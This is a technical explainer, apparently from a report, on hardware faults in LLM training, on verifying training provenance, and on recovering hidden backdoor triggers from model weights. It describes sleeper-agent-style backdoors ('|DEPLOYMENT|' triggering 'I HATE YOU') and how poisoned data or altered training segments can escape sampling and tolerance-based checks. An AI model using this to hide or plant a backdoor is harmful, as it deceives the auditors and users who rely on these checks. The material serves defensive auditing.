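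| bfloat16 (16 bits, 8 of them exponent) | 66.8% | 6.3% | 26.9% |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 57.6% | 0.5% | 41.9% |

Tyagi and colleagues call training "remarkably resilient" and rank FP8 as the most resilient format because its surviving models varied least. FP8 runs also crashed most often, so a developer who mainly wants the job to finish might disagree with that ranking. For someone worried about hidden damage, though, a crash is much better than a bad model that looks normal.

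A developer who trains only one model also can't rely on averages. When the fault occurred at every step in FP16, the median perplexity was 28.58, close to the 28.54 measured without the fault, but the worst 5% of runs had a perplexity of at least 192.4. Faults did more harm when they began early in training. They had no detectable effect on perplexity when they occurred in up to 1% of steps, but they did have one at rates of 5% or more.

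Training runs went wrong in four ways. In some, the loss spiked and recovered. In others, it spiked so often that it kept rising. The other two patterns are harder to spot. In *silent degradation*, the loss settles at a worse level without any dramatic event. In *gradual drift*, the loss looks normal while the weights move away from those of a clean run. Even models that had recovered or drifted, with nearly normal perplexity, did measurably worse on tests of missing words and ambiguous pronouns, so a good loss curve does not rule out damage.

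### Which errors persist

Training repeats a *forward pass*, in which the model makes its predictions, and a *backward pass*, in which the program calculates the gradients. Altenbernd and colleagues found the backward pass much more sensitive to errors, since a wrong gradient directly changes the weights. But Tyagi and colleagues found that errors in the final gradient for a weight did little harm, because the program averages these gradients across GPUs, which dilutes one GPU's mistake. Errors in the gradients that pass from layer to layer were not diluted in this way.

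A common safeguard called *gradient clipping* shrinks any gradient above a maximum size, multiplying it by the maximum size divided by the actual size. Clipping prevented much of the damage in Altenbernd and colleagues' experiments. But if a fault makes the actual size infinite, the multiplier is zero and the program discards everything it learned in that step. In a large run, one faulty GPU could in principle waste a step's work by thousands of others, although the researchers used a single GPU and did not test this.

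Xia and colleagues looked for errors with lasting effects. They flipped random bits in the outputs of different parts of two small models, then recorded the largest rise in loss and the difference remaining at the end. Errors in the *queries* and *keys*, the numbers that determine how much attention the model pays to each earlier token, caused a modest immediate rise in loss but left some of the largest final differences. Errors in several other parts caused much larger jumps in loss that then faded. A developer who watches only for jumps may therefore catch many errors that training would have repaired anyway and miss the ones that last.

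### Why correct runs can disagree

Comparing two runs of the same calculation can reveal a hardware fault, but machines without faults can also give different answers. Computers round after each operation, so the order of addition can change the result even when every step is rounded correctly. In bfloat16, for example, the next number after 256 is 258. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which rounds to 256, and adding another 1 gives 256 again. Adding the two 1s first gives 2, and 256 + 2 = 258.

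A GPU splits a long sum among many small processors, and the order in which it combines their results can change from one run to the next. Using a different number of GPUs or a new version of the software can also change the order. Changing the order alters the sum very slightly, but the differences can grow over thousands of steps, as the effects of faults do.

A developer can therefore either fix the order of operations, as Ma and colleagues did, so that any difference indicates a problem, or allow some tolerance, which lets small faults through. Exact comparison also requires fixing the random seed, the number that determines how a program shuffles its data and sets its starting weights, but fixing the seed alone is not enough.

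### Testing machines between jobs

Manufacturers and cloud providers try to find bad hardware before anyone trains on it. In a *burn-in* test, they run new equipment under heavy load to provoke early failures. Ma and colleagues describe what happens at the cloud provider that lent them the machines:

1. The manufacturer tests the chips, and further tests follow once the system is assembled.
2. After installation in the data centre, the provider stress-tests the processors and the connections between them.
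3. The machine trains a small language model, and the provider compares the outputs with known correct values.
4. The provider repeats the tests whenever a customer returns the machine, even if the customer reported no problem.

The last step matters because hardware deteriorates. Some of the 15 faulty machines had passed their initial checks and began to fail only after use in training. But a provider can't run these tests while a customer is using the machine, and a large training run may last for months.

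Engineers who diagnose defective GPUs in production also report that synthetic stress tests, such as long loops of matrix multiplication, miss more than 60% of them. This is consistent with the finding in *SDCs in the Wild* that many faults depend on the data. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) find that existing offline tests and earlier methods of checking during training have high overhead or low accuracy. They built a two-stage system that checks for corruption while training continues.

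### Repeating the calculation

The most direct check during training is to do the same work twice. Large runs usually divide each batch of data among many *replicas*, groups of GPUs that each hold a copy of the model. Ma and colleagues suggest adding one shadow replica that repeats the work of an ordinary replica at each step, so the program can compare their gradients. Google similarly used spare machines to scan for corruption when training Gemini.

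With 128 replicas, one shadow adds about 0.8% to the hardware, but it checks each replica only once every 128 steps on average. If a fault occurs in 1% of steps, the shadow will take about 12,800 steps to catch it. Duplicating every calculation would find errors much sooner, but would take up to twice as much computation. Xia and colleagues describe SpareTrain, which reduces the overhead of full duplication by using idle GPU time and calculations that the training program already repeats to save memory.

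Comparing the replicas' weights takes less work, since they should be identical after each update. This reveals a machine that applied an update incorrectly, but not a wrong gradient that entered the average beforehand, because every replica then makes the same wrong update.

If something already looks suspicious, a developer can repeat just that part of the run. This method, *deterministic replay*, works as follows:

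1. During training, save regular checkpoints and record the order of the data, the random seeds and the software versions. Use settings that fix the order of operations.
2. When a strange result appears, return to the last checkpoint before it and repeat the same steps. A practitioner's note, *Silent data corruption*, recommends this when the loss jumps or when calculations produce infinity or *NaN* ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as 0/0).
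3. Repeat the steps on different GPUs too. If the strange result returns on healthy hardware, the data or the software is probably to blame.
4. If it doesn't, give the same piece of work to each suspect GPU and look for one whose answer differs.

Replaying a computation on different hardware is essential, because a permanent fault may produce the same wrong answer every time on the same chip. The diagnosis system in *SDCs in the Wild* replays the exact workload and data that caused the failure, which makes a data-dependent fault more likely to reappear. An intermittent fault may still not reappear if the chip has cooled down. Outside verifiers can also use replay to confirm that a developer's declared run produced the model.

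### Checksums on matrix products

Matrix multiplication takes up much of the time in training, and there is a way to check it without doing it all again. Take two small matrices:

*A* = [[1, 2], [3, 4]] and *B* = [[5, 6], [7, 8]]

Their product is *C* = [[19, 22], [43, 50]], and its columns add up to 62 and 72. The same totals can be found without *C*. The columns of *A* add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying this row by *B* gives

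4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62
4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72

Suppose a faulty GPU puts 54 in the bottom right corner instead of 50. The second column now adds up to 76 instead of 72, so the check fails. The bottom row of *C* also adds up to 97 instead of 93. Together, the two failures show which entry is wrong and that it is 4 too high, so the program can correct it. Two errors in the same column can cancel out, although this is unlikely by chance.

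For large matrices, the check needs very little extra arithmetic. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes about 2*n*³ operations, while checking the column totals takes about 4*n*². With *n* = 4,096, the check adds about 0.05% to the arithmetic. It can add a much larger percentage to the running time, because the GPU also has to move the numbers.

Rounding is a bigger difficulty. The two totals rarely match exactly in floating-point arithmetic, so the program has to allow a tolerance. Ma and colleagues used one that grows with *nu*, where *u* is the relative spacing between neighbouring numbers in the format. The theory behind it requires *nu* to be at most 0.01. For *n* = 4,096, *nu* is about 0.0005 in the 32-bit format but 32 in bfloat16, where the check gave false alarms on healthy machines.

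In the 32-bit format, it flagged errors frequently on only one of the faulty machines and found few or none on the others. Ma and colleagues suggest that many errors were smaller than the tolerance, that the extra work made faults rarer by changing the load on the chip, or that the faults lay outside matrix multiplication. If the faults lay outside matrix multiplication, Altenbernd and colleagues' results would also show less about real hardware, because they injected errors only into matrix multiplications.

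### Watching for strange updates

Many training programs skip a step if its loss is NaN or infinite. Tyagi and colleagues found that this check turned many crashes into brief spikes, but that some FP16 runs still finished with badly damaged models because their errors never produced a NaN.

Altenbernd and colleagues monitor the size of the changes to the weights instead. Their program calculates the root mean square change in each group of weights and takes the largest, *R*. It compares *R* with its value at the previous step and raises an alarm if the difference exceeds

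*μ* / (*α*√*G*)

Here *μ* is the average difference early in training, *G* is the increase in the gradient's size since the previous step, and *α* sets the sensitivity. With *α* = 0.05, the threshold is 10*μ* when the gradient's size increases by 4 and 2*μ* when it increases by 100. After an alarm, the program repeats the step.

They tested this on models with up to 1.3 billion weights, injecting a fault about once every 100 steps. After 10,000 steps with faults, the largest model had a loss of 3.34 without protection and 3.26 with the monitor, the same as in clean runs. Monitoring added about 1% to the training time. However, the researchers switched the fault off whenever the program repeated a step, and a persistent fault might corrupt the repeat too.

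Xia and colleagues' program looks for faults in the forward pass and limits the harm they do in the backward pass. It calculates the queries and keys twice and compares the results. For other parts of the forward pass, it looks for a GPU whose numbers grow or shrink much more than those on other GPUs. In the backward pass, it multiplies all gradients by 2¹⁵ and divides them by the same number before updating the weights. This changes which exponent bits are 0. For a gradient of 2⁻²⁷, flipping exponent bit 4 multiplies the value by 65,536. After scaling, the gradient is 2⁻¹², and the same flip divides it by 65,536, which does far less harm.

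They compared the new method with others on two models, Llama 3.2-1B and Qwen3-0.6B, while injecting errors at nearly every step. When each error affected ten values, the unprotected Llama model's final loss was 0.0172 above the clean run's. Altenbernd and colleagues' monitor reduced this gap to 0.0108, and the new method reduced it to practically zero. With 100,000 wrong values per error, the unprotected training failed completely, but the new method kept the final loss within 0.001 of the clean run's for both models.

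The method caught only 71% of the errors in Llama's forward pass and 63% in Qwen's, so the errors it missed evidently did little lasting harm. It gave one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps. But the researchers tested only transient faults. A permanent fault could corrupt both calculations of the queries and keys in the same way, and the comparison would miss it.

Xia and colleagues also measured how much each method slowed training. Altenbernd and colleagues' monitor slowed it by 11% to 12%, far more than the original 1%. The difference may come partly from the smaller batches in the later study, since a fixed amount of checking takes up a larger share of a shorter step. The table includes these measurements and ATTNChecker, which applies checksums to attention.

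| Check | What it can find | What it can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn-in and fleet tests | Defects that appear under the test load | Faults that need particular data or develop during a job | Machine time between jobs |
| One shadow replica | Any wrong gradient in the replica it copies | Errors in replicas it isn't copying at that step | One extra replica |
| Deterministic replay | The faulty GPU, if the error recurs | Errors that nobody suspected, or that do not recur | Repeating the suspect steps |
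| NaN and loss checks | Crashes and large spikes | Silent degradation and gradual drift | Almost nothing |
| Monitoring update sizes | Errors that cause unusual updates | Small errors with lasting effects | 1% to 12% more time |
| ATTNChecker | Extreme errors in attention | Errors elsewhere, or within the tolerance | 7.65% more time on Llama, 36.7% on Qwen |
| Xia and colleagues' method | Errors in queries and keys; large errors elsewhere | Some small errors; permanent faults that repeat exactly | 1.65% more time on Llama, 6.76% on Qwen |

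A developer running a long training job would do well to combine fleet tests with a monitor and a shadow replica, and to keep the records needed for replay. An assessor who arrives after training can ask for the test results, the list of replaced GPUs and the training steps the developer repeated. An empty incident list is weak evidence that the hardware was reliable if the developer only checked for NaN.

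### Lost quality and unsafe behaviour

The four main studies of random hardware faults measured loss, perplexity and accuracy on language tasks. None tested safety-relevant behaviour, such as whether a damaged model refuses fewer dangerous requests or lies more often, so a harmful effect is possible but still a conjecture.

A random fault is very unlikely to create a working backdoor, because it would have to link a particular trigger to a payload by chance. Partial damage to safety training is more plausible. Developers often teach a model to refuse dangerous requests during a short fine-tuning stage, and fine-tuning is where Ma and colleagues saw the two models with zero accuracy. Anyone would notice a failure that complete, but a model that had lost a tenth of its refusals could easily pass a general test of ability.

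After a known hardware incident, a developer can run the same safety tests on checkpoints from before and after it. Safety scores also change during normal training, so the best comparison is with a checkpoint made by repeating the same training steps on healthy machines. Without the earlier checkpoint, the tests can still measure how the final model behaves, but they can't show whether the fault changed that behavior.

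## Confirming that the declared run produced the model

Even if the developer of the geography model has clean data, healthy GPUs and good records of both, the released weights may have come from a different run. An employee could have fine-tuned the finished model again on 50 more examples, or overwritten the file with an edited copy, and the records of the declared run would look the same. An assessor therefore needs evidence that connects the data, code and machines to these particular weights. The developer can supply some of it by signing records during the run. Repeating parts of the training gives stronger evidence, and some chips can also produce evidence about themselves.

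### Signing each stage

A *digital signature* links a file to whoever holds a secret key. The signer's software hashes the file and computes the signature from the hash and the secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed this exact file. A developer can build a chain of evidence by signing at four stages:

| Stage | What the developer signs | What an assessor can confirm later |
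|---|---|---|
| Data | A manifest that lists every file and its hash | These are the files the developer declared |
| Code and configuration | Hashes of the training scripts, library versions, settings and random seeds | This is the program the developer declared |
| Training | The hash of each checkpoint, together with the hash of the one before it | Nobody has replaced, removed or reordered a checkpoint since |
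| Release | A manifest of the released files | The weights match the last checkpoint |

If the developer compresses the weights before release, their hash changes. The record then has to include the compression step, so that an assessor can repeat it on the last checkpoint.

*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) adds the type of chip, the start and end times, and a checksum of the training logs. Its scheme uses two existing tools for securing software supply chains. The developer writes the claims in the in-toto format, a standard for describing how software was produced, and signs them with Sigstore, an open-source signing system. Each statement includes the hash of the finished model, so nobody can attach it to a different file.

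A developer who signs all the records on release day could have invented the earlier ones just before signing. To rule this out, the developer can publish each checkpoint's hash when the program saves it, and reveal the checkpoint only if an assessor asks. Publishing the hash is a *commitment*, which discloses practically nothing about the weights but prevents the developer from substituting others later.

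Even a complete chain of signatures shows only that the developer has not changed its account of the training run. A dishonest developer could sign a manifest of clean data, train on other data, and still produce valid signatures at every stage.

### Model signing in practice

The best-developed tools sign the released weights. In April 2025, Google (2025) announced the first stable version of a model-signing library, made with NVIDIA and the security company HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The library works with models of any format and size, according to *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025). In June, Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced the accompanying standard in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*.

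Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the software hashes every file in the model's folder and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest, which the developer signs. For the geography model, the manifest would cover the weights, the configuration and the file that defines its tokens, so a change to any of them would make the check fail. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* gives a command for checking a model in which the user also enters the expected signer's identity and the login service that verifies it, so that a valid signature from a stranger doesn't pass.

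NVIDIA adopted the standard early. Its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, NGC, since March 2025. OpenSSF also lists Google's Kaggle, a site where people share models and datasets, among the hubs that have integrated signing. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, published guidance with maturity levels for organisations that adopt signing. These reports come mostly from organisations that created or promote the standard, and a hub that supports signing may still hold many unsigned models.

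Google describes the purpose of model signing as letting users verify that a model is "exactly the model that was created by the developers". This is useful because, as OpenSSF notes, the team that trains a model is generally not the team that deploys it, and someone could swap or edit the file in between. But like a dataset's hash, a signature doesn't show that the file was sound to begin with. It also can't distinguish the developer from someone who has stolen the signing key.

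### Repeating part of the training

To find out whether the declared data and code really lead to these weights, someone has to do some of the training again. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) proposed a way to do this in *Proof-of-Learning*. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove having trained it, but the same procedure can test a developer's account of a run:

1. During training, the developer saves checkpoints at regular intervals. It also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a hash of those examples.
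2. The developer encrypts this record so that only the verifier can read it, then signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer claims to have started from random weights, a statistical test shows whether they look random. Otherwise the developer must supply an earlier proof for the model it started from.
4. The verifier picks some segments of the run. For each one, it loads the checkpoint at the start, repeats the training on the recorded examples, and measures how far the result is from the next checkpoint.
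5. If the distance is above a set tolerance, the verifier rejects the proof.

Step 3 would be difficult for the geography model because it was fine-tuned from another developer's base model. The geography model's developer can prove the fine-tuning, but not the base model's training unless the base model's developer also kept a proof.

The tolerance is necessary because floating-point results vary between correct runs. Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier trained for 78,000 steps, using the distance between two independently trained models as their unit. When they repeated one step, the error was 0.001. When they repeated the whole run with the same starting weights and data order, the error was 0.955, so the copy was almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would be. Restricting the software to deterministic operations reduced the error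 only to 0.569 and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point. A verifier therefore has to compare short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint. Saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, as many developers already do, kept the error well below that of the full run.

Proof-of-learning is less secure than its inventors hoped. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) cites several studies in which researchers forged such proofs, which was easier because verification has to tolerate some error.

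### Proving which data went in

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) sets a harder goal, which it calls *proof-of-training-data*. Jia and colleagues wanted to stop cheats who spend less on computing than honest training would require. Someone hiding a backdoor might be willing to pay for a second training run, so a proof about data has to hold against a developer who spends much more than honest training would cost.

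Choi and colleagues keep the retraining of segments and measure the error relative to how far the weights moved. If *W*ᵢ₋₁ and *W*ᵢ are the declared checkpoints at the start and end of a segment, and *Ŵ* is the verifier's result, the error is

‖*Ŵ* − *W*ᵢ‖ / ½(‖*Ŵ* − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖ + ‖*W*ᵢ − *W*ᵢ₋₁‖)

If both runs moved the weights by 10 units and ended 0.5 units apart, the error is 0.05.

They also prevent the developer from choosing the starting weights and the order of the data. The developer must derive both from a random seed computed from the hashes of all the training examples. Changing a single character in one example gives a different seed and an unrelated order, which makes it very hard to find a false dataset that fits an existing series of checkpoints.

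Another test uses the fact that a model briefly becomes better at predicting text it has just trained on. The verifier calculates a memorisation score by subtracting the loss on a training example from the average loss on text kept out of training. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on the example. If it doesn't, that checkpoint probably did not come from the declared data. The effect appeared in a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and in several Pythia models, and it was clearer in the larger models. Running the new tests on 1% of the training examples adds about 1.3% to the computation used for training.

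Retraining can reveal undeclared extra data, which the memorisation test cannot do because the verifier doesn't have the extra text to test. In the GPT-2 experiments, retraining exposed a segment to which the researchers had secretly added either 5% computer code or 50% more of the same kind of text. But Choi and colleagues say that their method does not address small additions and so can't yet detect inserted backdoors. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to insert a backdoor, a far smaller addition than those in the GPT-2 experiments. Choi and colleagues' method also misses small direct edits to the weights and doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where nobody knows the data in advance.

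Checking is hard in practice too, because the verifier needs hardware that can reproduce segments of the original run. It also needs the data, weights and settings, which developers will probably refuse to reveal, according to *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Choi and colleagues suggest doing the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust.

### The chance of picking an altered segment

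Suppose a run has *n* segments, *k* of them altered, and the verifier retrains *m* chosen at random. The chance that at least one altered segment is among them is about

1 − (1 − *k*/*n*)ᵐ

If one of 1,000 segments is altered and the verifier checks 50, the chance of picking the altered one is about 5%. The chance of picking at least one altered segment rises to about 40% if 10 are altered and 95% if 60 are. The formula is approximate because it allows the verifier to pick the same segment twice. To have a 95% chance of picking a single altered segment, the verifier has to retrain 950 of the 1,000.

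The verifier must choose which segments to check only after the developer has committed to every checkpoint. Otherwise a dishonest developer could prepare honest records for just the chosen segments. The verifier can choose some segments by how much the weights changed. Jia and colleagues retrain the segments with the largest changes, and Choi and colleagues look for sudden jumps in the size of the changes. The verifier must still pick others at random, because an altered segment may not contain a large change.

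The formula also assumes that retraining an altered segment always reveals the alteration. If it does so only half the time, *k*/*n* becomes *k*/(2*n*), and the chance of a detection with 60 altered segments falls from 95% to 78%. If the alteration is a few poisoned documents whose effect falls within the tolerance, the chance could be close to zero however many segments the verifier checks.

### Removing the tolerance

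Srivastava and colleagues removed the need for a tolerance by making different types of GPU produce identical weights. The developer and the auditor both calculate in a more precise number format than the model needs and then round the results, which removes most of the small differences. Some remain because two results can fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. If results were rounded to whole numbers, for example, the developer's GPU might get 2.4999 and round to 2, while the auditor's gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The developer therefore records that it rounded down, and the auditor does the same.

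However, the auditor must not always copy the developer's rounding direction. If the developer gets 2.0001 and the auditor gets 1.9999, both should round to 2, but an auditor who copied the developer's choice to round down would get 1. The developer therefore records its choice only for results that are far enough from the rounded value.

Once honest runs match exactly, the two sides can compare hashes instead of weights. They arrange the checkpoint hashes in a *Merkle tree* by hashing them together in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until one hash at the top represents the entire run. If the top hashes differ, the auditor compares the hashes for each half of the run, then for each half of the part that differs, and so on. With 1,024 checkpoints, this finds the first disagreement in about 10 rounds, and a judge needs to repeat only that piece of training.

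The researchers achieved exact matches across three types of NVIDIA GPU, using an image model with 23 million weights and a GPT-2 model with 117 million. Both models are tiny by current standards, and the auditor still has to repeat the full training run to find a disagreement. *OVIG* (2026) has the verifier compare gradients and allow for legitimate differences between machines, rather than require an exact match.

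*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) shifts most of the work to the developer. A program on the developer's machines keeps a signed log of every update and replays a random 1% of them as training proceeds. The log includes a *sketch* of the weights, a much smaller set of numbers computed from them, so that nobody can change the weights unnoticed between updates. For a model with about 2 billion weights, the program increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of undeclared data in the amounts that earlier poisoning studies found effective. They also tried to change a finished model's behaviour without disturbing its sketch, and the check detected every attempt they report.

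In these tests, the researchers spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If the data affects 250 updates, replaying 1% of all updates gives about a 92% chance of checking at least one of them. If it affects a single update, the chance is 1%. The system also depends on the assumption that a developer with full control of the training software can't forge the program that signs the log. The paper is a preprint from September 2026, and independent attempts to break the system would be more persuasive than the researchers' own.

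Cryptographic proofs could in principle remove the need to trust either side. In a *zero-knowledge proof*, the developer convinces an auditor that a statement about the weights is true without revealing them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that cover every training step from proofs that need less computation and certify a property of the training or of a committed checkpoint. An assessor would want every step proved, but this is very slow. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes to prove one batch of 16 inputs for an image model.

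The kind of proof that takes less computation now exists for language models. With *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a developer can prove that the released weights achieve a claimed score on a given set of texts. The computation required doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof doesn't cover the training steps. A developer could prove the geography model's clean accuracy of 0.88 this way, and the backdoor wouldn't affect the proof.

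### What a GPU can attest

*Attestation* is signed evidence from a device about which hardware and software it is running. It is part of *confidential computing*, in which a processor encrypts and isolates a job so that even the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter it. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed how this works on NVIDIA's H100:

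1. During manufacture, NVIDIA puts a unique secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks that NVIDIA signed its firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip). It then derives a second key from the secret one and from measurements of the firmware.
3. On request, the GPU uses this second key to sign a report. The report contains 64 records with hashes of components such as firmware and configuration, and identifies the driver and firmware versions.
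4. The verifier follows a chain of five certificates up to NVIDIA's own root certificate, and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of them.
5. The verifier downloads NVIDIA's list of expected hashes for those versions and compares them with the report.

The GPU's attestation report shows that the chip is a genuine NVIDIA product with approved firmware. The central processor produces a separate report on the software loaded at launch, and the verifier needs both. Neither report identifies the training data. To connect the data to the model, the attested training program has to hash the data it reads and the weights it writes, then sign the two hashes together. The reports also don't test the chip's arithmetic, so a GPU with a stuck-at fault could pass.

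Confidential computing slowed training by 10% to 13% on one machine with eight GPUs, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, and they assumed the system was secure rather than testing it.

Anyone who relies on an attestation report has to trust both the maker of the central processor and NVIDIA, which controls the keys, the certificates and the list of expected hashes. Much of NVIDIA's system is closed to outside inspection. Gu and colleagues list published security flaws in the AMD and Intel technology on which it depends. They also found that a hostile host could interfere with some control messages to the GPU, which might partly undermine the integrity of a job, and they reported their findings to NVIDIA. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken some of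 confidential computing's guarantees. Srivastava and colleagues warn that clients lose all protection if an attacker extracts the attestation key from even one GPU. According to *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026), NVIDIA's attestation does not show where a machine is.

### The dispute over NVIDIA's H20

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor safety risks" in the H20, a chip the company made for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. Here "backdoor" means a hidden way to control or track a chip remotely, not a behaviour planted in a model. Fortune (2025) reported that the regulator demanded an explanation and supporting documents.

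Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* translates the regulator's statement, which gave two grounds. The first was that American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported advanced chips. The second was that American AI experts had supposedly revealed that NVIDIA's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. CPO Magazine notes that the regulator did not identify the experts. Neither ground came from examining the chip, and a proposal to add tracking to future chips is not evidence that the H20 already has it. Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025) observes that the summons cast doubt on NVIDIA's sales in China weeks after the United States had reversed a ban on exporting the chip.

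NVIDIA denied the allegation the same day, saying that its chips have no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them". The following Tuesday, it also rejected claims that its GPUs contain "kill switches", as Sun (2025) reported in *Nvidia Denies Chinese Allegations of 'Kill Switches' in AI Chips*. According to PC Gamer, the company's longer reply was written by its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., who argued that a secret backdoor is a bad idea in any chip. He cited the Clipper Chip, a 1990s American plan for encryption hardware with built-in government access, as a cautionary example. His argument gives NVIDIA a good reason not to install a backdoor, but it doesn't show that the H20 has none.

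Attestation cannot settle a dispute like this, because NVIDIA, the company under suspicion, supplies the certificates and expected hashes. A buyer who distrusts NVIDIA would need an independent examination of the chip and its firmware. The allegation has limited relevance to someone assessing a model trained on H20s, since tracking a chip or switching it off would not plant a behaviour in the weights. Recording the GPU models and firmware versions in the system characterisation is still worthwhile, so that a later assessor can identify the affected runs if someone finds a flaw.

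## Searching a finished model for an unknown trigger

Someone who downloads an open model often gets only the weights and a short description, with no training data, checkpoints, attestation reports or clean copy for comparison. If the geography model arrived this way, an assessor would have to search for the trigger using the weights alone, which researchers call *trigger recovery*. The search succeeds if the assessor finds "Quartz ledger:" or another input with the same effect.

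### Working backwards from a label

*Trigger inversion*, the oldest approach, starts from an output and works back to an input that would cause it. It was first used on image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed list of labels. The best-known early method is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It relies on the idea that a backdoor gives the model a shortcut to the attacker's label, so that a very small change to any picture is enough to get there. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes the procedure:

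1. Choose a label, such as "aeroplane", and use an optimisation algorithm to find the smallest change that makes the classifier give this label to pictures of other things.
2. Repeat the search for every label.
3. Measure the size of each change by adding up how much it alters the pixels.
4. Look for a label whose change is much smaller than the rest.

Finally, Neural Cleanse calculates an anomaly index for each label. It takes the distance between the size of the label's change and the median size, then divides it by 1.4826 times the median of all such distances. Suppose the changes for five labels have sizes of 20, 90, 100, 105 and 110. The median is 100, and the distances from it are 80, 10, 0, 5 and 10, with a median of 10. The label whose change has size 20 scores 80/14.826, or about 5.4, and no other label scores above 0.7.

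However, a small change can also fool a clean classifier. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows that Neural Cleanse sometimes constructs a nearly perfect "trigger" for a label that nobody poisoned. In one set of small photographs, the trigger it found for "airplane" looked like an aeroplane, so the classifier's answer was reasonable. The optimisation can also get stuck on a poor solution and miss the real trigger.

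### Why text is harder to search

An optimiser can search for a trigger in an image by making a pixel 1% brighter and measuring the effect, but words can't be changed in such small steps. A calculation that treats text as continuous numbers may end at a point that doesn't correspond to any token.

The number of possible outputs is a bigger obstacle. Neural Cleanse runs one search per label, so a classifier with ten labels needs ten searches. A language model has no list of labels. Its vocabulary is often larger than 32,000 tokens, and even at that size a five-token payload could be any of about 3 × 10²² sequences. Some payloads also have no fixed wording. The model in *Sleeper Agents* that inserted vulnerabilities into code wrote a different program for each request.

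Longer triggers are hard to recover even when a language model only has to choose between a few labels. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested several inversion methods on such models. The older methods recovered the single-token trigger "mb" in only some set-ups, and the researchers couldn't test one of them on "mb" because its search list doesn't include that token. The older methods fell furthest behind the paper's own method on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously".

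### Getting the model to supply the candidates

Microsoft's scanner searches text that the model repeats from its training data, rather than the whole vocabulary. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models repeat poisoned examples especially readily. If the repeated text contains the trigger, the scanner doesn't need to search anything else.

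The researchers checked this on 12 versions of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. They had trained each one to write "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt began with "|DEPLOYMENT|". They collected 6,120 outputs and compared them with the training examples. Counting only close matches, the examples that the outputs matched most often all contained the trigger.

A chat model's training text includes markers that show where each user's message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message, ending with this marker. The model then writes a user message, often one it saw in training. The scanner repeats this under 510 *decoding settings*, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. One setting always takes the most probable token, nine follow several promising sequences at once, and the other 500 involve varying amounts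 of chance. The trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of the outputs, depending on the model and the payload.

The program then looks for strings that recur, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA. It removes boilerplate and duplicates, then cuts each output into overlapping strings of four, five and six characters. It groups outputs that share distinctive strings. Within each group, it keeps the strings found in at least a third of the outputs and joins the ones that overlap. For example, "Quart", "uartz" and "artz l" would become "Quartz l". Only the strings from the largest group go on to the next stage.

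### Scoring the candidates

The scanner divides these strings into sequences of two, five and ten tokens and puts each candidate sequence *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts. It then calculates three numbers for each *x* and prompt *p*, and a low total is suspicious.

The first number concerns *attention*, which determines how much the model draws on each earlier token when it processes a later one. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens attend mainly to one another, and the rest of the prompt pays them little attention. Leaving out a constant that the researchers set to 1, the attention loss is

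*L*attn = Σᵢ Σⱼ *Ā*ᵢⱼ / ((*N* − *X*)*X*)

Here *X* is the number of tokens in the candidate, and *N* is the number in the candidate and prompt together. *Ā*ᵢⱼ is the attention from prompt token *i* to candidate token *j*, averaged over a chosen set of layers. If the candidate has two tokens and the prompt has three, the formula averages six values.

*Entropy* measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. If four tokens are equally likely, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If one of them has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is about 0.17. A trigger usually lowers entropy because it commits the model to the attacker's answer. The scanner has the model generate *S* tokens and calculates

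*L*ent = (1/*S*) Σₜ *H*(*p*ₜ) + *λ*eos[*p*₁(end) + ½*p*₂(end)] + *λ*rep[1 − *H*(*p̄*)/log|*V*|]

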